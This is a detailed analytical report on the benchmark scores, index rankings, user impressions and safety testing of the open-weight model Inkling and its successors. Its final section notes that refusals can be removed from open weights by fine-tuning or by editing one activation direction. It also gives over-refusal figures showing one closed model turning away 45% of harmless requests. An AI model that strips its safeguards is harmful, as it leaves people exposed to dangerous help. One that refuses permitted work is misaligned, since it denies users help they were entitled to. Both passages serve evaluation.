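GLM's leads on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench are too large to be luck, but the leads of GLM, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified could be. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling's advantage over Nemotron is one question. AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so the full range of scores, from Nemotron's 94.2% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.9%, covers less than two questions.

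The calculation is somewhat too conservative because all the models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, but it also doesn't account for differences between harnesses. In one table of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used a simpler rule, treating differences within one point as noise.

The company's own figures also changed. The copy of the model card on Hugging Face lists Inkling at 1233 on GDPval-AA instead of 1238, and at 1.0 on AA-Omniscience instead of 2.1. By July 30, its MCP Atlas score had risen from 74.1% to 76.0% on the full set of tasks. That 1.9-point revision is larger than Inkling's 0.9-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro at launch, but much smaller than its lead of about 30 points over Nemotron on the same test.

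### Inkling-Small

Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, and 42 layers, compared with Inkling's 66. It takes the same kinds of input as Inkling. Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small's scores on July 15 and published new scores with the weights on July 30, after more training.

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small, preview | Inkling-Small, released |
|---|---|---|---|
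| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 29.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.6% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 52.7% | 64.7% |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| IFBench | 79.8% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| MMMU Pro | 73.5% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| Audio MC | 56.6% | 49.6% | 54.9% |

The released Inkling-Small matches or slightly beats Inkling on most of these tests with much less computation. A GDPval-AA task takes Inkling-Small about 550 trillion operations and Inkling about 2,350 trillion, counting two operations per active parameter for each token written. Inkling-Small also scores higher on GDPval-AA, 1269 to 1238.

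Inkling-Small is much worse than Inkling at recalling facts, answering fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. The extra training between the preview and the release did not improve its score. Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap on its knowledge test, where Inkling-Small scored 31% and Inkling 40%, and called this typical of models with fewer total parameters. A model can use one method of reasoning on many problems, but it has to store each obscure fact separately. Customers who let the model search their documents or the web may hardly notice the difference.

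Thinking Machines credits several changes for Inkling-Small's strength. It started training the model later, which let it improve the pretraining. It then used Inkling as the teacher in on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes answers and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. It also spent two more weeks on reinforcement learning for coding. Training the larger model therefore contributed part of Inkling-Small's ability.

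Those two weeks are the most likely reason for the 12-point rise on Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis scored both released models at 55% on that test, which is lower than the company reported but supports the claim that they are about equal at coding.

The launch scores soon looked less impressive as harder tests came out. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Inkling-Small scored 5% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 25%. A model can fix 80% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and still produce almost no changes that a maintainer would accept.

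## Inkling's place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on every model under the same conditions and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. This avoids most of the problems with Inkling's launch table, where many of the rivals' scores came from their own developers. Inkling scored 41 on the day of its release and 12 in late November. The firm replaced most of the tests between those dates, so the two scores are on different scales.

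### How version 4.1 worked

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index on June 16, a month before Inkling came out. The index is a weighted average of ten results from nine benchmarks. Each result runs from 0 to 100, so a test with a weight of 6% can add at most 6 points. Half of the weight is on GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test how well a model works through many steps with software tools. The firm had just dropped IFBench, on which Inkling later had one of its best results, because it no longer separated the top models.

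GDPval-AA has the most weight and is scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, instead of a percentage. A panel of AI judges compares two models' work on the same office task and picks the better one. The firm turns the wins and losses into ratings, with human performance set at 1000. Inkling got 1238 and GLM-5.2 got 1524. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 286 points means the judges would prefer GLM's work about 84% of the time.

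GLM-5.2's results show how the firm converts a rating into index points. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives all ten of them. Nine add up to 40.8 points and the total was 51, so GDPval-AA must have added about 10.2 of a possible 20, or 51%. The rule that the firm publishes for AA-Briefcase, another test with Elo ratings, gives almost exactly that:

(1524 − 500) / 2000 = 51.2%

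For Inkling, the same rule gives 36.9%, or 7.4 points.

### Where the 41 points came from

| Test | Weight | Inkling's result | Inkling's points | GLM-5.2's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20% | 1238 Elo | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 16% | 55% | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 23.7% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 29.7% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
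| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 8% | 40% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 46% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | 87.2% | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | about 67% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 6% | 5% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 37% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Total | 100% | | 41 | 51 |

τ³-Banking, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and the two Omniscience results carry 44% of the weight and gave Inkling about 17 points. Most of the rest came from Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA. The figure for AA-LCR is simply what remains after subtracting the other nine from 41. Because the firm rounds its scores, the true value could be anywhere from about 3.3 to 4.7 points.

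Inkling earned 5.2 points from GPQA and 0.3 from CritPt, although each test counts for 6% of the index. A model's total therefore depends heavily on how many easy tests Artificial Analysis includes, which became important in the autumn.

Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA account for about two-thirds of GLM's ten-point lead over Inkling. Inkling was ahead only on correct factual answers. The disagreement over Inkling's Terminal-Bench score makes little difference to its total, which would have been about 1.4 points higher if Artificial Analysis had used Thinking Machines' own figure of 63.8%.

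### Sixth place at best

Artificial Analysis called Inkling the leading American open-weight model. The next three were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38, Google's Gemma 4 31B at 29 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 24.

Five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Inkling, so it ranked sixth at best among open-weight models on the day of its release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 both in June and on July 30, when Artificial Analysis compared it with Inkling-Small. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 scored 44, Kimi K2.6 scored 43 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 42. DeepSeek V4 Flash was just behind Inkling at 40.

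A one-point gap on the index means little, because the error in a Terminal-Bench gap, roughly 7 percentage points, can by itself change the index gap by 1.1 points. The order of MiMo, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash could easily be due to chance. Inkling's three-point lead over Nemotron is more likely to be real, and GLM's ten-point lead over Inkling is far too large to be due to chance.

### What a 63% hallucination rate means

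Inkling's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 63%, which sounds as if most of its answers were false. The firm actually divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (100 − right)

For Inkling, that comes to about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, 8 wrong and declined 2 would have a hallucination rate of 80%, though few people would call it unreliable.

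| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of attempts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 40 | 38 | 22 | 63% | 49% |
| Inkling-Small | 31 | 39 | 30 | 57% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 21 | 54 | 28% | 46% |

The last column, which leaves out partly right answers, shows that both models were wrong almost half the time when they answered. GLM's much lower hallucination rate therefore comes mainly from attempting fewer questions. Inkling would suit a user who wants as many correct facts as possible and checks them, while GLM would be safer for a user who can't check answers, because it declines more often.

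Inkling would probably have scored higher by declining more questions. If A is the share of right answers and W the share of wrong ones, Omniscience adds this many points to version 4.1:

8A + 4 × (1 − W / (1 − A))

Given Inkling's results, answering one more question raises the total only if the chance of being right is above about 64%. About half of Inkling's attempted answers were right, and its least confident answers were presumably right less often. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to decline when it was likely to be wrong, so either the company set the threshold for answering below 64% or the model's estimates of its own accuracy are wrong.

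### Tokens per task

The firm also measures how many tokens a model writes per task on average. Inkling averaged 25,000, well below the 37,000 to 43,000 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, though all three scored higher.

MiniMax M3 scored higher without writing more. It averaged 24,000 tokens and scored 44, three points more than Inkling. It also uses only 23 billion active parameters to Inkling's 41 billion, and multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the computation for each task:

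(23 × 24,000) / (41 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54

M3 scored higher than Inkling with about half the computation. Thinking Machines Lab's claim of efficient reasoning holds when Inkling is compared with the largest Chinese models in the company's launch table, but Inkling was not the most efficient open-weight model of its time.

### From 41 to 12

Artificial Analysis changed the index repeatedly between Inkling's release and late November. The table leaves out a few small patches, such as 5.0.1.

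| Version | Date | Main changes | Weight on private tests | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 16 | More weight on work with tools | 20% | 41 |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | New graders, updated τ³-Banking | – | – |
| 4.2 | September 4 | GPQA out, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in | 40% | about 31 (estimate) |
| 4.3 | September or October | Harder Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench-AA for τ³-Banking | 45% | 25 |
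| 5 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science in, three older tests out | 60% | 12 |

In its August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade answers in three tests and reported that most scores moved by less than a point. A few moved further, including GLM-5.2, which rose from 51 to 53, judging by a comparison that Simon Willison published on August 17.

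Version 4.2 was a much bigger change. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA because the best models had nearly mastered it. GPQA had contributed 5.2 points to Inkling's score with only 6% of the weight. One replacement was AA-Briefcase, in which models work on multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. Inkling's Elo rating on it was 839, which converts to 17%. The other was GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion on a checklist.

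For version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks. It also replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, in which a model works across simulated business applications and scores zero on a task if it breaks any safety rule. Artificial Analysis' Portuguese-language page *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, which lists this version's tests, gives Inkling's score as 25.

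Inkling's July results are almost enough to reproduce that 25. With version 4.3's weights, the tests that have published or inferred results for Inkling give these points:

| Test | Weight in 4.3 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 2.5 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | 3.7 |
| SciCode | 10% | 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, both results | 15% | 5.9 |
| AA-LCR | 5% | 3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 3.0 |
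| CritPt | 10% | 0.5 |

These add up to about 23.5. The other three tests are GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. The smaller model scored 8.0%, 0.5% and 4.1% on them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*. If Inkling did about as well, they would add 1.1 points, for a total of 24.6. The close match is partly luck, because the firm also adjusted its Elo scales and corrected some answer keys. Still, a model with the same abilities as in July should score about 25.

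The same method gives the estimate of 31 for version 4.2. Six points of the fall therefore came from replacing two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, which together had 15% of the weight.

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index again for version 5. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, which by this estimate had contributed almost half of Inkling's 25 points. It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, each weighted at 15%. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-Omniscience with harder or cleaned-up versions. The firm warns that results on the new Omniscience and on HLE-Diamond, the revised Humanity's Last Exam, are not directly comparable with the old ones.

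Other models fell as well:

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | – | 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 | – | 20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | – |
| Inkling | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Inkling-Small | 40 | – | 13 |

Effort settings may differ between some columns, but that is a minor factor because Inkling-Small's two settings on version 5 are only three points apart, while its score fell by 27. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the best comparison for Inkling because it was one point ahead both before and after losing 16 points.

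### What the lower position does reveal

Inkling also fell relative to other models, which a harder test can't fully explain. On version 4.3, Inkling scored 25, above the median of 19 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. On version 5, it scored 12, while Artificial Analysis gave a median of 23. The median rose even though every model in the table above that has a version 5 score fell sharply. The models included in the median must therefore have changed, with newer ones added and some older ones probably dropped.

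The clearest evidence that newer models had overtaken Inkling comes from August, before the big changes to the index. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. This open-weight model has less than 3% as many parameters as Inkling, yet it scored 11 points higher than Inkling had at its debut about a month earlier, on nearly the same test.

Version 5 also showed a weakness in long, independent work. The most detailed results are for Inkling-Small at the "high" effort setting, where it scored 10. About half of that came from AA-Omniscience. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science make up 40% of the index's weight but together added less than 0.3 points. Inkling-Small scored 0.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is one success in 198 attempts (three at each of 66 tasks). It had scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although at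 a higher effort setting. Inkling's total is close to Inkling-Small's, so its results on these tests are probably similar.

The terminal tests give no credit for a job that is almost finished, so a score near zero shows little about how close a model came. Many other models also did badly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best open-weight model scored 13%, and most scored under 10%. A newer model than Inkling is a better choice for large projects done without supervision. Version 5 of the index is a poor guide to performance on short questions and small, well-defined coding jobs, because Artificial Analysis removed most of the tests that resemble them.

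Some of the fall could also be because the old tests overstated Inkling's ability. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and Artificial Analysis tripled the weight on private tests between versions 4.1 and 5. In the move from 4.3 to 5 alone, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12. But the new tests were also harder, and the index doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Inkling's own results are mixed evidence, since it did well on AA-Omniscience, which was already mostly private, but very badly on CritPt, whose solutions are also private.

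### The later Inkling models on the same scale

In July, Inkling-Small scored 40, one point below Inkling. Weaker results on τ³-Banking and factual recall lowered its score by about 1.9 points relative to Inkling's, and small gains on most of the other tests added back about 1.3. Inkling-Small got a higher rating on AA-Briefcase, 917 to 839, in less than half as many turns. The two models passed nearly the same share of the checks for correct work, so the higher rating seems to come mostly from the judges preferring how Inkling-Small presented its work.

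The latest table, in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, uses version 5.0.2 and dates from late November:

| Model | Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | $1.18 | 21.3 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | $0.59 | 14.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 13 | $0.20 | 3.8 |
| Inkling, "xhigh" effort | 13 | $1.35 | 9.7 |
| Inkling, "high" effort | 11 | $0.62 | 4.2 |
| Inkling-Small, "high" effort | 10 | $0.06 | 1.7 |

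Inkling scores 13 here instead of 12. Version 5.0.2 includes a small update to Terminal-Bench, and a fraction of a point would be enough to change the rounded score. At its highest setting, Inkling costs more per task than any other model in the family. Inkling-Small gets the same score for less than a sixth of the price.

Inkling 2 Small gained 18 points over Inkling-Small. Results from Artificial Analysis show where most of them came from:

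| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 912 Elo | 1527 Elo | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 46% | 2.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 12% | 29% | 1.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 39% | 73% | 1.7 |

Inkling 2 Small improved on Omniscience mostly by declining more questions, which Thinking Machines had wanted the first Inkling to do. It attempted 53% of the questions, down from 77%, while its share of correct answers rose only from 32% to 34%.

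Inkling stood out for its brevity in July, but Inkling 2 Small averages about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and costs almost six times as much. Thinking Machines Lab credits the progress to more efficient pretraining and one large reinforcement learning run. Longer reasoning probably contributed too, but nobody outside the company can say how much without a test of Inkling 2 Small at 37,000 tokens.

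Inkling 2 Small scored 31, close to the best open-weight models. In late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the models with released weights at 32, while Claude Opus 5.5 led the whole index at 58. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its weights were not out yet. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that Moonshot planned to publish them by November 4. If it did, the best open-weight score was already 15 points above Inkling 2 Small's when Inkling 2 Small appeared on November 5. Inkling 2 Small's own weights had not been released at that point.

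Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, the same as Qwen 3.8 27B and a Chinese model called Nanbeige4.3-33B. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), it uses the equivalent of 5.4 billion active parameters per token, counting the layers that run three times. It averages 152,000 tokens per task, compared with Qwen's 110,000. The firm says Mini uses about 2.8 times less compute than Qwen, although its rounded figures for size and tokens give a ratio of 3.6. A task costs $0.59 with Mini and $3.53 with Qwen. For people who don't need the weights, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna is cheaper at $0.15 per task and scores 28.

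Mini outscores the original Inkling by seven points and is small enough to run on a MacBook. But both Inkling 2 models accept only text and images, and Artificial Analysis tests speech separately from the index. Customers who need audio input may still have a reason to choose Inkling or Inkling-Small, whatever their scores on version 5.

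## What people found when they used it

Benchmarks mostly score answers that a program or another model can check. People who use a model also notice whether its work looks good, whether it responds to correction and whether its writing is tiresome to read. For Inkling, the evidence on these points ranges from blinded votes to an engineer's remark on a podcast.

### Blinded votes on web apps

Design Arena is a site where people compare the work of AI models without knowing which model made it. According to Huge Magazine (2026), a user enters a prompt, four models respond at the same time, and the user votes on the results in pairs. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Thinking Machines Lab published the ratings for web apps in its announcement, and Inkling's was 1257.

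On the usual scale, a model rated d points below its opponent should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

| Opponent | Rating | Inkling's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1333 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1329 | 40% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1275 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1260 | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1249 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1185 | 60% |

GLM 5.2's 18-point lead means voters would prefer its app about 53% of the time and Inkling's 47%. Someone who compared the two models on ten apps could easily prefer Inkling. A gap that small would need roughly 1,500 direct votes to reach twice its standard error. Even against the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling should win about four votes in ten.

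Inkling is seventh in the company's chart, but Latent Space reports that Design Arena ranked it ninth, so the chart probably leaves out two higher-rated entries. Design Arena also called it the highest-ranked American open-weight model for this kind of work.

These are good results, but they cover a narrow skill. Voters judge a finished app by how it looks and behaves, so they are unlikely to notice a security hole or code that is hard to change. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Inkling easily on Terminal-Bench but is only three points ahead here, so a model can apparently be much better at command-line work and score only slightly higher with voters on web apps.

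### Real jobs in Agent Arena

Inkling did worse in Agent Arena, where people use models for their own work, such as writing code, looking things up or preparing documents. Arena, the company that runs it, assigns models to sessions at random, so no model should get easier jobs on average. It measures five signals in the sessions and compares each model with the average model on the leaderboard. The difference is called "net improvement" and can be negative.

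Arena (2026) published these results for Inkling on July 20:

| Signal | What Arena measured | Net improvement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash recovery | How quickly the model got a command to work after an error | +6.4% | 18 |
| Confirmed success | Whether the user finally clicked "approve" or "disapprove" | −5.6% | 29 |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist | −0.9% | 35 |
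| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it | −10.4% | 35 |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints | −18.0% | 38 |

The five results average −5.7%. Inkling ranked 30th overall and ninth among open models.

Most of the shortfall comes from what users wrote. If praise outnumbered complaints on 60% of tasks for an average model, the figure for Inkling would be 42%. The feedback users gave by clicking was much more favorable. This may be because different people leave each kind of feedback, but perhaps Inkling also finished many tasks in a way that annoyed the users who requested them.

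The low steerability score should worry anyone who wants to work with Inkling interactively, because mistakes are normal in long tasks and users want the ones they point out fixed. At the time, the score covered only what happened after a correction, so it doesn't show how often Inkling needed correcting. Since September 30, Arena has also given models credit for getting things right the first time.

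Inkling's best result, on Arena's old bash signal, is also its least reliable. The signal covered only sessions in which a command had failed, and it counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. A model could therefore make many errors and still score well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes these flaws and the measure that replaced the signal on October 12, which counts failures per command. The original result does have some support from Michael Elabd, whom Latent Space lists among Tinker's customers and who separately praised Inkling's error recovery on long tasks.

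By August 18, Inkling had slipped to 11th among open models, with a score of −6.8%. Newer models had joined the board and raised the average, so Inkling's score could fall without the model getting worse. Arena put Inkling-Small just behind it at −7.0%, and the smaller model cost $0.09 per task compared with Inkling's $0.20. The gap in scores was small, as it was in most of the benchmarks, so customers who want an agent for everyday work would lose very little by choosing Inkling-Small.

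Agent Arena gives better evidence about ordinary use than Design Arena does, because its users bring whole tasks and stay to see the results. But those users chose a free public site, and their work may not resemble a particular company's.

### Small tests with images and sound

Hugging Face staff tried Inkling on five questions about images, including a physics problem in Turkish, a bar exam question and a question about drug interactions. They photographed a screen with watermarks to make the text harder to read, and ran each question at three levels of thinking effort. The table gives the number of tokens Inkling used.

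| Question | Medium effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 1,893 | 2,367 | 3,688 |
| Physics | 1,357 | 3,323 | 3,314 |
| Physics, in Turkish | 1,435 | 2,129 | 3,162 |
| Bar exam | 1,117 | 2,137 | 1,676 |
| Climate infographic | 1,378 (wrong) | 3,859 | 6,000 (ran out of tokens) |

Inkling answered four of the five questions correctly at medium effort and all five at high effort, which used nearly twice as many tokens on average. At maximum effort it used still more tokens and again got wrong the question it had missed at medium. The staff thought medium was a good compromise.

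They call these "vibe evals", which is a fair label, since a model that gets only 55% of such questions right would still get five out of five about one time in twenty. The notes on how Inkling worked are more useful than the score because customers can use them when writing prompts. Inkling usually copied out the text in the picture before answering, and it did better with multiple-choice questions because it could examine the options one by one. It used extra tokens on vague questions because it first had to work out what the user meant.

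Inkling used fewer tokens on audio, between 105 and 778 on six spoken questions in English, Russian and Chinese. Its only failure was a logic problem at the lowest effort. In one Russian clip, it chose the right answer even though the speaker also mentioned some of the wrong ones. The staff concluded that more effort improved its reasoning but not its hearing.

Alex Kirillov of Thinking Machines made a stronger claim on launch day, that Inkling avoids the loss of intelligence many models show when a question is spoken instead of written. Another researcher asked for better evidence. Six questions are too few to provide it, but a simple test would be to give the model several hundred questions both in writing and as speech and compare the scores.

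Hugging Face also had an interest in the launch, because it hosts the weights and paid for two hours of free use on release day. But its staff published the failures as well as the successes, and included the images, recordings and answers so anyone can check their judgement.

### Individual impressions

The day after the release, Willison asked Inkling to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, a request he makes of most new models. He then converted the picture to an ordinary image file and asked Inkling to describe it. Inkling described the bicycle, clouds and hills in detail but described the bird as looking like "a stork or seagull".

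Inkling may have drawn the pelican poorly, in which case its description was reasonable, or it may have failed to recognise a good drawing. Showing the picture to a few people or to another model would help to show which. Overall, Willison found "a lot to like about this release" and thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models.

A longer attempt to describe Inkling's character appeared in the Semaphore newsletter. *What Thinking Machines’ Inkling Is Really Like, Part I* treats the model as an art critic might treat a new body of work. The reviewer found that Inkling usually:

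- gives its conclusion at once, then breaks the explanation into labelled sections and nested bullet points;
- names the particular claim it is unsure about, instead of adding a general warning;
- ends by offering to continue in a specific direction.

The reviewer called the result "faintly managerial" and noticed a resemblance to ChatGPT, which several of the company's researchers had worked on. Inkling's jokes weren't funny, but its examples were less predictable than those of other models. When asked for its most surprising fact, it explained that cells from a pregnancy can remain in the mother's body for decades.

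The reviewer admits spending too little time with Inkling to judge it firmly and writing the review partly with the model's help, so the text isn't an independent sample of either's prose. The review doesn't cover images or sound because the platform accepted only text. The reviewer gives Inkling's knowledge cutoff as April 2026 without citing a source, and that date isn't in the model card.

On AA-Omniscience, Inkling often gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, so it may not be as trustworthy as its precise statements of uncertainty suggest. Those statements make an answer easier to check only if they mark the claims that are actually doubtful. The reviewer did not test whether they do, and it would be hard to judge from a few conversations.

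Chris Hay, a Distinguished Engineer at IBM, said on the company's podcast, "I've played with it. It's pretty good." He also liked the unusual architecture. Brodsky's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* reports no tasks or comparisons from him, so the remark shows only that an experienced engineer wasn't disappointed. IBM makes its own open-weight models, called Granite, so it is a rival of Thinking Machines Lab but also has an interest in promoting open-weight models.

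None of these people gave Inkling and a rival the same set of tasks. They were self-selected, mostly wrote within days of the release and used different settings, so their overall verdicts should carry little weight compared with the Arena results. Their descriptions of Inkling's habits deserve more weight, because a small sample is enough to show a habit that appears in almost every answer, and anyone with access can check for it. An index score doesn't measure Inkling's tendency to use nested bullet points, which may matter more to a customer who writes to patients or voters than a few points on a science exam.

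### How researchers received it

Researchers who follow open models mostly saw Inkling as a strong first release that was still behind the best Chinese models. On launch day, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it a "clear step up from Nemotron Ultra". He placed it a little behind GLM 5.2 on agent benchmarks and behind Kimi K2.6 on images and sound. Two weeks later, in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) ranked the company's models as the best open-weight models built in the United States. They said Inkling was not the strongest for its size compared with its Chinese peers, but called Inkling-Small "really competitive".

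These views agree closely with the Intelligence Index but don't independently confirm it. Lambert's launch-day comparison was explicitly about benchmarks, and many other reactions that Latent Space collected were about the published scores or the architecture, not work done with the model.

Some people who used Inkling were more positive. Elabd found its reasoning "sharp and concise" and its tool calling strong. Others liked that it didn't flatter them. Tinker's own X account helped spread this kind of praise, so it is hard to tell how many users agreed. Agent Arena offers a partial check on tool calling. Inkling had a respectable, close to average result for avoiding calls to tools that don't exist, but this measure doesn't cover whether a model chooses the right tool or uses it well.

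The critics had a reasonable case too. One commentator, who posts as scaling01, thought the benchmarks were "not that great" and described Inkling as roughly another Kimi K2.6, three months after that model came out. scaling01 also suspected that the company had hurried to release it before new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, but had no evidence. *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, a newsletter post, calls the benchmarks "waifish" but the direction promising. Another commentator, teortaxesTex, even counted the middling scores in Inkling's favour, since they might mean that the company had taken fewer shortcuts to raise them, though they could also mean that the model is weak.

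At least one popular claim about Inkling was partly withdrawn the same day. The researcher who posts as jxmnop called it the only open-weight model made without distillation (training on another model's answers) from OpenAI or Anthropic. After others pointed out that Thinking Machines had used answers from Kimi K2.5, jxmnop wrote, "apparently they did distill lol." The company had disclosed its use of Kimi K2.5 in the announcement, so some of the early enthusiasm clearly came from people who hadn't yet read it closely.

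Several researchers praised the announcement for its technical detail and its acknowledgment that stronger models existed, but Willison was disappointed by the short model card. Raschka wanted experiments that would justify the unusual architecture. On Hugging Face, one user asked for a smaller "Flash" version, and Inkling-Small partly met that request two weeks later.

In November, Lambert called the next-generation Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, though far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Brand and Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), published on December 2, he put Amazon's new Ergo model ahead of it, with a score of about 38 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

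## Safety testing before and after release

A company that offers a model only as a service can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close accounts, but a company that publishes the weights can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, and it can't take the copies back. The signatories of an industry letter in favour of open models, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If Thinking Machines Lab deleted Inkling from its own page, a user's mirror on Hugging Face and all private downloads would remain.

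People who have the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Thinking Machines Lab wrote in its safety policy essay of July 31, 2026, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". It cited research showing that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove refusals. Honest developers can therefore use refusal scores to predict how Inkling will treat their users, but judging the danger from a determined attacker requires knowing what the model can do without refusals.

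### Refusal scores

FORTRESS is a benchmark of requests about weapons and violence. Its adversarial half contains harmful requests that a model should refuse, and its benign half contains similar-looking but harmless requests that a model should answer. StrongREJECT contains plainly harmful requests. These results come from Inkling's model card, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
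|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
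| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused almost every harmful request but also turned away 45% of the harmless ones. How much that matters depends on who is asking. Suppose a chemistry teaching service gets 1,000 requests like those in FORTRESS, and only 10 of them are harmful:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 | 445 |
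| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8 | 19 |
| Inkling | 2.2 | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.2 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.4 | 15 |

Compared with Inkling, Fable 5 would stop about two more harmful answers and refuse about 400 more legitimate users. If one of those two answers could help somebody make a weapon, the extra refusals may be justified, but a teaching service would probably choose another model. A model can reduce harmful answers without refusing more legitimate users, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both halves of the test.

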